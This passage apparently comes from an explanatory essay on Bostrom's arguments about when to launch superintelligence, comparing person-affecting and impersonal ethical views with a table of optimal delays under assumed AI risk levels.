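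Several readers wanted more attention to other ways of saving people alive today, such as slowing ageing without superintelligence, or cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a later launch, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. One critic replied that the paper tests the effect of a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely one is. This is a reasonable complaint, since even a moderate chance of slowing ageing within twenty years would make waiting safer for most people under fifty.

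### Whether the papers of 2003 and 2026 conflict

The two papers are consistent. The first says that safety dominates on an impersonal view and that speed matters a great deal on a person-affecting one, and the second works out the person-affecting case in detail. The essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* likewise says that the choice between speed and safety depends enormously on how much one cares about people who don't exist yet.

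We can see how much it depends on this by putting both views into the same formula. In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder's model gives the same rule as Bostrom's formula if m₀ is humanity's yearly risk of destruction from other causes and m₁ is zero. The table assumes no discounting and an AI risk that falls by a tenth each year. It sets humanity's yearly risk from other causes at 0.2%, an illustrative value from the earlier discussion of catastrophes.

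| What people lose by waiting | Yearly risk | Best wait if AI risk is now 20% | Best wait if AI risk is now 50% | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lives, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| Individual lives, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 11 years | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's whole future | 0.2% | 23 years | 31 years | 2% |

Even on the impersonal view, the best wait is decades, not millions of years, because after a few decades of steady progress the remaining AI risk is so small that other dangers matter more. The 2003 paper calculated how long a delay would be worth accepting for a given gain in safety, but it did not claim that a delay that long would produce the gain.

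It is still hard to follow both papers' advice, because there can be only one launch. A person who thinks that both existing and future people matter has to combine the two answers. If they simply added up the expected value on each view, the impersonal view would win almost every time, because its numbers are so much larger. Bostrom suggested to his critics that the person-affecting view might be represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for different ethical views bargain and no view wins just because its numbers are the largest.

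One reader altered Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, and found the results very sensitive to the change. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would lengthen from eight months to about eleven years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

On both views, never launching superintelligence would be a great loss if it could eventually be made safe. Existing people would miss their chance at much longer lives, and a ban that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently limit humanity's potential. So on either view, the best pause is one that people can end.
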